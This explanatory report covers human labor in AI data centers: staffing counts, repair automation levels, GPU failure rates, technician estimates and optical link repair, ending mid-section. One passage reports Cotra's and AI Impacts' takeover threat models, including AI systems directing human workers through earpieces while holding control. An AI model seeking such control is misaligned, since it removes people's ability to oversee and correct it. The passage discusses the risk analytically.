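# Human Labor Still Required to Run and Maintain AI Data Centers

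## The parts of an AI data center and the people who work in it

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers can run with nobody in the room, but people have to maintain and replace the equipment. Servers fail, cables get dirty, pumps wear out, batteries age, and newer machines regularly arrive to be installed. In 2026 people still do most of this physical work, although software now does much of the monitoring and companies are testing robots on some of the repairs.

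JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the audit commission of Virginia's legislature, sorts data centers by who uses them. An enterprise data center belongs to a single company, such as a bank, that keeps its own computers there. The owner of a colocation data center rents out space, power, cooling and security to tenants who bring their own machines. Hyperscale data centers, by far the largest, serve the big cloud and AI companies. JLARC found that a typical data center once needed a few megawatts of power but now needs more than 100, and that some campuses need more than 1,000. In November 2026, the biggest AI site tracked by Epoch AI, a research group, had about 1,037 megawatts available for its computers, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

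### The layout

The computers stand in data halls, large rooms with long rows of racks. A rack is a steel cabinet that holds equipment in stacked slots. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, describe racks as high as 52 units of 4.4 centimeters each, or about 2.3 meters. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, say that pulling out heavy hardware at head height or above is hard even for a skilled technician.

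Engineers call each server in a cluster a node. An AI node typically holds four or eight GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that suit AI because they run many calculations at once. A large training job runs on thousands of nodes, which constantly exchange data through switches and many cables. Short links use copper, while longer ones use glass fiber with a plug-in module called a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Storage servers hold the training data and saved copies of the model on flash drives and hard disks, and some operators keep older data on magnetic tape.

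Rooms and yards for electrical and cooling equipment surround the data halls. According to JLARC, a data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that workers have to replace when they break down. The site also has loading docks, storerooms for spare parts, and offices. A fence with lights, cameras and a guarded gate runs along its edge.

Electricity reaches a large campus over high-voltage lines. The preferred level for modern campuses is 230,000 volts, according to JLARC. Transformers step the voltage down, and switchgear (cabinets of breakers and switches that route and isolate high-power circuits) divides the supply among the buildings. The current then usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics carry the load after a grid failure until the generators start. At the rack, power supplies convert the current to the low-voltage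 direct current that chips use. The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a pump and heat exchanger that passes the heat to the building's water loop. That loop carries the heat to chillers or outdoor coolers, which release it into the air. Fans remove the heat that the liquid doesn't absorb.

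Equipment varies between sites, and it partly determines which workers each site needs. At its Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft (2025) planned closed-loop liquid cooling for most servers and evaporative cooling, which consumes water on hot days, for a smaller share. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses a campus known as Stargate, Oracle (2025) said gas turbines would eventually supply backup power instead of the usual diesel generators. A turbine plant needs operators and mechanics that diesel generators do not.

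### The jobs

Server technicians, also called data center technicians, are the workers most likely to handle GPUs. At Microsoft, they set up servers, find faults, and inspect and upgrade hardware. Critical environment technicians look after the building systems that the servers depend on. Microsoft's *Meet our Critical Environment Technicians* says they oversee cooling and power and respond to emergencies, and the company counts them among its most common data center staff. Facilities engineers, mostly mechanical and electrical, plan that work and supervise changes to the building's equipment.

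Many of the other workers are employed by outside companies. Electricians, pipefitters and security guards are often contractors, though JLARC found them working full time at one site. Vendor specialists, who work for the firm that made the chiller or the UPS, come to service it or to repair something the resident staff cannot open or are not allowed to open. Someone on site has to let them in and stay with them.

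Much data center work is done remotely or automatically. Administrators have each managed hundreds or even thousands of servers from their desks for well over a decade, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. They restart machines, move workloads off a faulty server, and reroute traffic in software once the cables are in place. Chillers run automatically and alert an engineer when they need attention. At QTS, a data center operator, logins to the remote management portal rose by 30 percent in the first three weeks of Covid-19 restrictions, and users spent twice as long on it. Customers stayed away and the sites kept operating, but operators' own staff still went in, so this mainly showed that many customer visits had been unnecessary.

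People still have to do the physical work, such as pulling a module out of its socket, cleaning a fiber, carrying a 100-kilogram server, tightening a bolt on a busbar, or opening a valve that has no motor.

### Remote hands and tickets

An arrangement that the industry calls remote hands links the two sorts of work. An engineer elsewhere, perhaps on another continent, diagnoses the problem and decides what to do, and a technician on site carries out the physical steps. Owners of colocation buildings often sell this as a service to tenants who have no staff nearby. Large AI companies use much the same system internally, with software increasingly doing the engineer's part.

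Hong and colleagues describe how repairs usually proceed in Microsoft's cloud. A software service detects a failure and creates a ticket with the location of the part and what to repair or replace. A skilled technician is assigned the ticket, walks to the rack and does the job. Most physical repairs take days from start to finish, while a fraction with high priority take hours. In its job advertisement *Data Center Technician*, Microsoft says it expects staff to complete tickets in line with performance targets for each type of task.

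So technicians now do less diagnosis but no less physical handling of equipment. Steven Carlini of the equipment maker Schneider Electric suggested, according to Data Center Dynamics, that operators of in-house data centers hire guards with basic mechanical skills and have them swap plug-in parts. He also mentioned companies experimenting with repairs guided over Zoom. This might work for a power supply that slides out of its slot, but it is harder to imagine for a liquid-cooled node worth several hundred thousand dollars or a live electrical panel.

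### Counting the staff

Data centers have few permanent jobs for their size, and published counts of those jobs differ, mostly because they include different groups of workers.

JLARC's figures are the most careful. Industry representatives told the commission that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one for every 650 square feet. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and at its height brings about 1,500 workers to the site. About half of the 50 full-time workers are contractors, so statewide totals depend heavily on whether contractors are counted. JLARC's staff estimated that Virginia's data centers had over 8,000 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2023, including contractors. The economic model that the commission paid for has only 4,400 direct jobs in operations, a yearly average over a slightly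 longer period, because it leaves out contractors, including most of the guards and electricians.

None of that is specific to AI, and the 50-person building is small by current standards. The figures for AI campuses come from the companies and local officials. Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site when it completed the first Fairwater facility in June. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the site's computing power at 369 megawatts, which works out to about 1.5 jobs per megawatt. Meta (2026) expects about 300 operational jobs at a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, or 0.3 per megawatt. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* lists 1,000 jobs and five gigawatts for Meta's much larger site in Richland Parish, or 0.2 jobs per megawatt.

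| Site | Power | Permanent jobs | Where the job figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 369 MW for computing, July 2026 | nearly 550 | Microsoft's count on completion |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | about 824 MW for computing, November 2026 | nearly 1,700 | Oracle's projection, with a nearby expansion |
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana | 1,000 MW planned | about 300 | Meta's projection |
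| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5,000 MW for computing planned | 1,000 | Opportunity Louisiana's projection |

The figures vary widely enough to cast doubt on the whole column. Only the Fairwater figure is for people already at work, and it is unclear whether it includes contractors. In October 2025 Microsoft projected approximately 500 "full-time employees and contractors" for the site, but by June 2026 it mentioned only full-time employees. Meta does not specify whether its 300 include contractors. If they are all Meta's own staff and the site resembles the Virginia ones, the total workforce could be twice as large.

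Job estimates for the Abilene data center campus vary widely, but they measure different things. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a promise of at least 57 jobs, a legal minimum, while Crusoe, one of the developers, expected more than 100. Eight months later, Oracle projected nearly 1,700 for the finished campus plus an expansion.

Staff numbers seem to grow more slowly than power. A rack that draws five times as much power as an older one does not need five times as many technicians. Microsoft expects to have about 800 full-time employees in Mount Pleasant once a second facility opens in 2028, and Epoch AI projects that computing power at the site will by then have risen about sixfold, to 2,263 megawatts. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's projection may cover buildings that the 800 jobs do not.

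Staffing also depends on the business model. Revelio Labs' *Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026), an analysis by a workforce data company, found that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale operators. This is partly because colocation firms have tenants to look after. On-premises sales and customer support staff make up 11 percent of their employees, against 0.8 percent at the hyperscale companies. Nearly 60 percent of the hyperscale companies' employees are engineers, many of whom can work at a headquarters far from any data hall. The absence of contractors from the data may exaggerate the gap, but if they make up about half of a crew, as in Virginia, they explain only a factor of two. A hyperscale campus may well have more people in total, since it can exceed 2.5 million square feet, while the colocation campuses in the comparison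 are around 100,000.

Revelio Labs' forecast deserves less trust than its comparison. The company expects the roughly 700 data centers under construction in the United States to create 700,000 to 2.5 million new on-premises jobs. That is about 1,000 to 3,600 per site, whereas Meta expects 300 at a gigawatt campus.

Uptime Institute's *The people challenge* (2020) covers a much broader workforce than the staff on site. Uptime, which certifies data centers, estimated about 2.0 million full-time equivalents worldwide in 2019 and forecast nearly 2.3 million for 2025. These figures include contractors and cover more than 230 job roles, from design through construction to operation. Many of these people never enter a working data hall, but a site with 300 staff depends on them, and a count of only on-site workers leaves them out of the labor behind AI.

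### The minimum crew

Some staff are on site in case something fails. Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, wrote that Uptime recommends having at least one to two qualified operators on site at all times in Tier III and Tier IV facilities, the upper two of its four tiers of reliability. A Tier III site can keep its computers running while technicians take any one piece of power or cooling equipment out of service, and a Tier IV site can also keep them running through an unexpected fault. The operators walk rounds, watch the building's control system, operate equipment and respond to alarms.

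Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each, 4.2 people would be enough if nobody took time off. To account for absences, Van Loo's method divides the 8,760 hours in a year by the hours each person is available. If holidays, sickness and training leave about 1,750 working hours per person, the result is five. Keeping two operators on duty at all times therefore takes ten employees, and each gate with a permanent guard takes another five. This minimum crew largely determines staffing at small sites, while staffing at large sites depends more on the volume of work. In JLARC's 50-person building, covering two operator posts and one guard post would take 15 people. At Fairwater, ten operators would be less than 2 percent of the staff.

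Van Loo argues for having people on site because one fault often sets off others. An automated building may correct a single fault by itself, but the situation can worsen quickly while an on-call operator is still driving in. He drew on Uptime's database of incidents and near misses. Redundant equipment accounted for 38 percent of the "saves", the cases in which something averted an incident, while proper maintenance and technicians who spotted trouble early accounted for 42 percent. Operational causes, including fatigue, ignorance of a system and skipped procedures, accounted for 39 percent of actual incidents, so people also cause many of the problems they are there to prevent. The figures are more than a decade old, and Uptime sells staffing assessments. The advice may still be right, but a neutral test would compare similar sites with and without night crews.

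The people on shift also need to be qualified to operate the equipment. One data center that Uptime assessed had two or three people on every shift, which looked generous, but only two people on the entire staff were qualified.

### Levels of automation

Hong and colleagues proposed a scale of repair automation, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

- Level 0, no automation: skilled technicians do every task by hand.
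- Level 1, operator assistance: technicians use automated devices, which do not work without them.
- Level 2, partial automation: machines do specialized tasks autonomously under human supervision, or a person controls them from a distance (teleoperation).
- Level 3, high automation: machines complete whole tasks from end to end with limited supervision.
- Level 4, full automation: machines do every repair in the data center, and none needs human supervision.

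Most data centers were at Level 0 when the scale appeared in 2024. Microsoft's own prototype repair robots, which handle network parts, were somewhere between Levels 2 and 3. A single building can be at several levels at once. For example, a machine might clean fibers at Level 2 while people replace every failed server by hand.

The scale covers little besides repair. A site could reach Level 4 and still employ guards and people to receive deliveries, and the definition allows for humans who oversee the work from elsewhere on the site without entering the halls. Hong and colleagues also believe that Levels 3 and 4 will come more easily once Level 2 works, but experience with self-driving cars gives some reason for doubt. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree about how soon machines could replace human labor altogether.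 Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that the time needed to reach 99.99 percent then proved very hard to predict. A data center whose robots handled 99 percent of repairs would still need a technician for the rest.

### Three meanings of "without staff"

Companies and journalists speak of data centers that run "lights-out", "unmanned" or "without staff", and they can mean quite different things.

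The most modest version is the unattended site, where technicians come to replace parts and service the plant but nobody is present between visits. EdgeConneX, which runs small sites away from the main markets, built its business on this idea. Its chief information officer told Data Center Dynamics that a two-megawatt site could not pay for three engineers, 17 security people and two maintenance workers, so the company manages power, cooling and doors remotely. A gigawatt campus can afford many times that staff, and it has far more hardware failures each day.

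A remotely operated site would have robots in the halls and people controlling them from somewhere else. The work would still require human labor, and the operator may save little except travel and floor space. Remote operation would change where the workers live and how many sites each of them can serve.

Only an autonomous site would involve no people. Machines would have to diagnose faults, make repairs, bring in spare parts, guard the building and fix one another. Even Level 4 does not meet this standard, and neither does any site that needs a delivery driver.

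The difference matters for AI risk, because an AI system that cannot maintain its own hardware depends on people who can. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued in a January 2026 essay that AIs would have to be self-sufficient, including being able to repair their power supply and make new chips, before they killed every human, or they would stop running too. AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier made a similar case, pointing out that GPUs last only about five to seven years. Cotra does not consider this much of a safeguard, because she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks. In the debate with Lee, she imagines workers with head-mounted cameras and earpieces following an AI's directions, as remote-hands technicians follow an engineer's.

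## Finding and replacing failed servers and GPUs

In a large training job, each GPU works on its share of a step, exchanges results with the others, and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next step. One failed GPU can therefore leave thousands of healthy ones idle, and the whole job then restarts from a checkpoint, a periodically saved copy of the model.

Because an idle cluster is so expensive, operators resume a job without waiting for a technician to repair the failed server. Software usually restarts the job on other hardware within minutes. The broken server may sit for days until a technician gets to it.

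| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Checks the hardware and the job's progress | Investigate faults that set off no alarm |
| Isolation | Takes the server out of the job and blocks new work | Occasionally mark a bad server themselves |
| Restart | Brings in a spare node and reloads the checkpoint | Usually nothing |
| Remote reset | Restarts the program, the GPU or the whole server | Usually nothing |
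| Ticket | Diagnoses the fault and names the part | Diagnose the hardest cases |
| Physical repair | Nothing | Reseat or replace the part |
| Validation | Runs stress tests, often for hours | Try another repair if the server fails |
| Return to service | Opens the server to new jobs | Usually nothing |

### Getting the job running again

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. Without such checks, a job could hang for about ten minutes before a communication timeout exposed the fault. Meta's research clusters check each node every five minutes, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). If a GPU is unreachable or has an uncorrectable memory error, the scheduler removes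 the node immediately and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is milder, the scheduler removes the node after its current job finishes.

When one server in a training job fails, the others stop too, so it can be hard to tell which one failed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that traces which GPUs are waiting for which, back to the one holding up the rest. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. ByteDance accepts less precision in exchange for speed. When a job hangs, its software may remove a group of eight machines even though only one or two are faulty, and test them all later.

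Automation sometimes reacts too slowly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions nodes that engineers had to mark as unhealthy manually because the software had not yet done so.

The job then needs a replacement server. A spare server on warm standby has already passed its checks and loaded its software. In *AIReSim*, a simulator of cluster failures built with Meta, Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026) give the example of a job that needs 4,096 servers and starts with 16 extra, so it can lose up to 16 before the scheduler has to find more. Operators may also keep a second pool of servers that do other work until a training job needs them. This leaves less hardware idle, but stopping the other work takes time.

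A job needs few standby servers because servers mostly fail one at a time. Wan and colleagues estimate how many are likely to fail in a day and keep enough standbys to cover 99 percent of days, which came to four for a job on 1,024 servers. Without standbys, finding new servers at Meta could take up to five minutes. Even with them, restarting a job on 98,000 GPUs took about ten minutes, mostly because the GPUs had to reconnect and reload their programs.

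Spare nodes make repairs less urgent, so most technicians can work ordinary shifts. Repairs are still necessary unless the operator is willing to run on less and less hardware, because the spares eventually run out.

In 2024 Meta reported that its Llama 3 training run, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and needed significant manual intervention only three times. Those three cases concerned keeping the job running. They did not include interruptions where software replaced a failed server with a spare, even if a technician later had to change a GPU. Hardware caused most of the interruptions, so technicians almost certainly made many more than three repairs.

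### Reset, diagnosis and repair

Many faults disappear after a restart. Nvidia's GPUs report errors as numbered codes, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, sorts them by remedy. Some memory errors only require restarting the program. A fault in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, requires resetting the GPU, and a GPU that the server can no longer reach requires rebooting the server. Software can do all of this remotely.

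If the server still fails its tests, it needs a repair ticket. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google decides which part to replace. The server goes offline and runs stress tests for many hours. Software then uses the results to choose among more than 100 replaceable parts. Google used to rely on many hundreds of rules that engineers wrote and updated. It now also uses a neural network trained on past repairs and on a map of how the parts connect.

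Suppose a server stops detecting two of its eight GPUs. If both depend on the same internal connection, the model usually recommends repairing that connection. If they depend on different connections, it identifies the GPUs or the board that holds them as the likely cause. In another case, a bad memory module was slowing down the data connections around it. The old rules called for repairing both the memory and the connections, while the model learned to recommend repairing the memory first.

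The software then assigns the technician a repair. If the suspected fault is in a processor, the technician usually reseats it first, replaces it if that fails, and replaces the motherboard as a last resort. Reseating often works because poor electrical contact can cause such faults. After each attempt, the server goes through the tests again, and if it keeps failing, an expert technician takes over the diagnosis.

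Google compared the model with the rules by randomly assigning machines to one or the other. With the model, on servers with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the share of cases with an automated diagnosis rose from 83.1 to 93.9 percent and average downtime fell by 18.3 percent, though the downtime figure comes from only 225 repairs and has a standard error of 7.6 points. On Google's own AI chips (TPUs), downtime fell by 16.1 percent over 2,567 repairs, with a much smaller standard error. Better diagnosis reduces the number of wasted repairs, but the remaining repairs still have to be done, and Wen and colleagues note that servers wait even longer for a technician than for the tests.

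*SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes a cluster of up to 2,144 AI chips of a new type. At first, operators had to notice each failure and file a support ticket, and another team then verified the failure and removed the machine. By August 2025, software did these steps and moved the workload to a healthy machine. The average time to get a working machine back into the cluster fell from 55.5 hours in March to 5.0 hours.

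| Part of the recycling time | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 26.8 hours | 0.6 hours |
| Validating the node | 28.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Physical repair | left out | left out |

The calculation assumes that a replacement is available immediately. In practice, according to the SIGMA team, the main delay was an outside company's schedule for servicing the chips, and repairs often took several days. The team's summary gives different figures, 116.4 and 11.9 hours, without explaining why. By either pair of figures, automation eliminated most of the delay before and after the repair but did not speed up the repair itself.

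Pattabiraman and colleagues assume in their simulator that an automated repair takes 30 minutes and a manual one takes three days. They chose these times as plausible examples, without measuring them, but Microsoft's experience suggests that three days is realistic.

### Swapping a liquid-cooled tray

In many recent AI racks, each server is a flat tray that slides into a slot. Designs differ, but a technician who replaces a liquid-cooled tray has to do roughly the following:

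1. Find the rack and slot, compare the label with the ticket, and check that the tray has no work running and no power.
2. Unplug the network cables at the front and note which port each one came from.
3. Release the latches and pull the levers that free the tray from its power and data connectors. On some designs the coolant couplings separate and seal at the same moment, while on others the technician undoes the hoses by hand.
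4. Slide the tray onto a lift, or carry it with a colleague, and wipe up any drops of coolant.
5. Open the tray and replace the faulty part, or move the drives and network cards into a new tray.
6. Line up the tray with its rails and push it in until the power, data and coolant connectors all engage.
7. Close the levers, plug each cable back into its port, and look for leaks.
8. Restore power, confirm that the tray starts, record the serial numbers, and pack the old part for return.

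The software depends on technicians to do this properly and to record what they did. Wen and colleagues say that wrongly recorded repairs cause errors in their training data. They also limit their experimental method for choosing repairs to actions that technicians have taken before in similar cases, because a strange instruction, such as swapping a high-voltage component while the power is on, might damage the hardware.

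Validation matters because some servers return with the same fault or arrive with a new one. On Microsoft's cluster, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, before training began, which suggested some nodes had been faulty from the start. The platform now tests every node before a job can use it.

### How often servers fail

The largest recent dataset comes from Meta. Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 interruptions in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about nine interruptions a day for 74 days.

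| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on PCIe, the connection between parts inside a server | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 6.2% |
| Kernel faults (in the operating system) | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 5.5% |
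| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 2.9% |

Meta describes 78 percent of the interruptions as hardware-related, using the term broadly. Causes that point to a faulty component, including silent corruption, add up to about 65 percent. The total reaches 78 percent only if it also includes host maintenance, reboots and the few unknown cases. Some of the component faults also didn't require a new component. For example, a firmware bug had locked some drives into a read-only state. The 78 percent is therefore not the share of interruptions that end with a technician at the rack.

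Lablup's data cover a much smaller cluster of 63 nodes with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, where several Korean companies trained a language model in late 2025. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Five were NVLink errors, and the rest included memory errors, GPUs that their servers could no longer detect, and nodes that became unreachable or slow. Lablup checked 751 measurements, such as temperature and power, for warning signs before ten of the GPU failures. No single measurement gave warning across the different types of failure, so simple alarms would not let technicians replace most parts in advance.

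Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node from a job. Operators repeatedly excluded two of the three because they had become slow, not because they had broken down, and a slow node delays every other node in the job. A few bad servers evidently cause a large share of the trouble. Pattabiraman and colleagues suggest keeping a failure score for each server and retiring those that fail too often, which would save technicians from repeatedly repairing the same machine.

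Failure rates differ almost threefold between clusters. The last column of the table below applies each rate to 12,500 servers, which would hold 100,000 GPUs at eight per server.

| Cluster | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | One failure at 12,500 servers every |
|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1, 16,000 A100 GPUs, 2023–24 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 B200 GPUs, 2025 | 4.9 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, 2024 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
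| Meta RSC-2, 8,000 A100 GPUs, 2023–24 | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, reported in 2026 | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

Failure rates are not all measured the same way across clusters, and the rate on a single cluster can change a lot over time. On RSC-1, one of two research clusters studied by Kokolis and colleagues, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. A driver bug caused one rise, and bad network links on a handful of nodes caused another. New types of chip can fail far more often. Microsoft's early cluster had 5.5 disruptions a day with more than 1,600 chips, roughly ten times as many per chip as Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

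### Meta's 18 minutes

Salpekar and colleagues also write that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, but this does not follow from the rate in their own paper. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Smaller servers would not fully explain the gap, since even with four GPUs in each, the interval would be 25 minutes.

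The most likely explanation is that Meta took the figure from its older research cluster. RSC-1's rate of 6.5 gives 81 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not show how they got their number, which they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. Another possibility is that very large clusters fail more often per server, because they need more layers of network equipment and may, like Meta's, span several buildings.

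How serious the problem looks depends on how often failures occur. If a job fails every 18 minutes and loses ten minutes to each restart, it trains only 44 percent of the time, a figure Meta uses to argue for a new training method. With a failure every 50 minutes, a job using the old method would train 80 percent of the time. Failures every 18 minutes would also require nearly three times as many repairs.

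### How many technicians this takes

A simple formula gives the number of technicians a site needs at work on an average day:

**technicians = repairs per day × hours per repair ÷ productive hours per technician-day**

The first term is the hardest to estimate because operators publish data on interruptions, not repairs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU cluster in which restarting the training program could resolve 73 percent of failures. Over 19 large jobs at ByteDance, a plain restart resolved only 22.7 percent, and undoing a recent code change resolved another 9.2 percent. That leaves roughly 27 to 68 percent of failures that might need hands-on repair. The upper end is probably too high, since some of those failures would need only a remote reset.

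The table below shows three cases for a site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. The shares and the hours per repair are assumptions. The hours include fetching the part, walking to the rack, doing the work, completing the ticket, and repeating the repair if the first attempt fails.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per day | 29 | 29 | 81 |
| Assumed share that need hands | 25% | 50% | 70% |
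| Repairs per day | 7 | 14 | 57 |
| Assumed technician-hours per repair | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Assumed productive hours per technician-day | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Technicians at work each day** | **1.2** | **4.8** | **38** |
| Employees needed to cover the whole year | 2 | 8 | 63 |

In the last row, each employee again works 1,750 hours a year, or about 219 shifts, so staffing one position every day takes 1.67 people.

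IBM's experience supports the middle case. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that the vendor had to make the repair in many cases. If those rates are per server, a site with 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day.

Eight employees would be a small share of the staff at such a site. If each GPU and its share of the equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site uses about 150 megawatts, and at Fairwater's ratio of 1.5 jobs per megawatt it would employ about 225 people. Even the high case is only slightly more than a quarter of that total.

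Technicians also do a lot of work that the formula leaves out. They replace redundant fans and power supplies, whose failure does not stop a job. They also maintain network and storage equipment and install new machines. Installation leads to many repairs, some of them urgent, because Google's contracts require a certain percentage of the machines in a new cluster to work before the customer takes it over. Technicians then have to quickly fix difficult faults that could otherwise wait. A new site may therefore need many more people in its first months than the formula gives.

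### Hardware designed for quicker service

Manufacturers can reduce the labor by shortening each repair. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, introduced in January 2026, have modular trays with no internal cables, so technicians have fewer connections to undo, mix up or leave loose. Nvidia says the trays make assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster than with the previous generation, Blackwell.

The figure comes from the manufacturer and describes the best case. It also combines servicing with assembly, which happens mostly in factories. If the figure held for every repair, and one of the two hours in the middle case were spent working inside the tray, that hour would shrink to about three minutes. The other hour, spent fetching parts, walking, handling the tray and completing the ticket, would remain, so the site would need 2.5 technicians a day instead of 4.8.

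Downtime would fall by much less, since the server would still spend hours in testing and have to wait for a technician. Sites will also keep older servers for years after new ones arrive.

### Silent data corruption

Some faults, such as silent data corruption, take up far more of an engineer's time than a technician's. A chip with this fault produces wrong results without reporting an error. The servers in a training job constantly combine their results, so a mistake on one can spread to all of them. The first sign may be a sudden jump in the model's error rate, or a calculation that doesn't produce a valid number. Bad training data or a bug in the code can cause the same symptoms.

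Numerical problems of this kind caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta has since built a test in which a server repeats the same short training run under fixed conditions. A healthy server should get identical results every time.

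Ordinary tests miss many of these faults. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches about 70 percent of them, and in one case engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. The company now finds a faulty machine by rerunning a small version of the job on machines grouped in two different ways. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, for example, the software first tests six groups of four neighbors, then six new groups formed by taking every sixth machine. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, machine 13 must be the faulty one because it is the only machine in both groups.

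The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usually true. Only 1.23 percent of failures in ByteDance's large jobs required it. Incidents with invalid numbers took an average of 71 minutes and at most two hours to resolve, compared with ten seconds for an ordinary GPU memory error.

Once engineers know which server is at fault, a technician can replace the part as in any other repair. Until then, the server keeps interrupting the job. Meta's seven servers caused 37 interruptions, about five each, so engineers would have avoided 30 of them by catching each server after its first fault.

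## Repairing cables and optical links

A training job can use a GPU only while that GPU can exchange data with the others, so one bad cable can make a healthy server unusable. Hong and colleagues explain that operators don't duplicate every cable in a GPU cluster because the spares would cost too much and use too much power. Software can bring in a spare server, as it does after a GPU failure, but a technician still has to go to the rack and repair the connection.

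### Types of link

The type of cable depends mostly on distance. Over a few meters, operators use direct attached copper, a simple cable with a plug at each end. For medium distances, they buy cables with transceivers built into the plugs, called active electrical cables if they use copper and active optical cables if they use glass fiber. For longer links, such as those between distant racks, the fiber and transceivers come separately, and a technician cleans them and plugs them together on site.

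The joint between fiber and transceiver in an active optical cable can't be opened, so dirt rarely gets in, but a fault in one plug means replacing the whole cable. When the fiber and transceivers are separate, a technician can replace just the failed part, but dirt can collect at every joint.

Some links fail completely, while others flap, alternating between working normally and losing many packets of data. A common cause of flapping is dirt on the end of a fiber. The dirt's effect can vary with temperature, humidity and vibration, so a link may work when the technician arrives and fail again that night. The network resends lost packets, so users of a flapping link may notice only delays.

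In AI training, those delays spread to healthy machines. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) simulated two servers with 16 GPUs in total and cut the link capacity of one GPU by 50, 75 and 88 percent. Each time, the standard communication schedules slowed to the speed of the bad link. The researchers then built software that measures traffic during training and shifts data away from slow links. In their simulations of large clusters, the software made jobs with degraded links train up to five times faster. Software like this would give technicians more time to get to a bad link, but they would still have to do physical repairs such as cleaning the fiber.

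### The repair ladder

Hong and colleagues report that Microsoft's technicians repair a link by trying the quickest remedy first and moving to a slower one only if the link fails again. Each new failure creates another ticket, so a persistent fault can take several visits.

The quickest remedy is to reseat the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This works surprisingly often, because it reboots the module and can restore electrical contact, since even gold contacts corrode. The hard part is reaching the module, because a switch can hold up to 96 transceivers, with hundreds of cables in the same rack. Each transceiver has a pull tab, but technicians sometimes find it easier to tug on the cable than to get a finger to the module. A robot's gripper needs space too, and its vision system has to recognize tabs that differ in shape, color and stiffness across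 dozens of designs.

If the link fails again, the technician separates the fiber from the transceiver, then inspects and cleans both. An 800-gigabit link uses eight fibers in a single plug, each carrying 100 gigabits, and the technician has to check every one. Fingers are clumsy with parts this small, and a careless touch can add dirt or scratch the glass. Robots also have to handle different plugs, such as those with flat end faces and those with end faces cut at an eight-degree angle.

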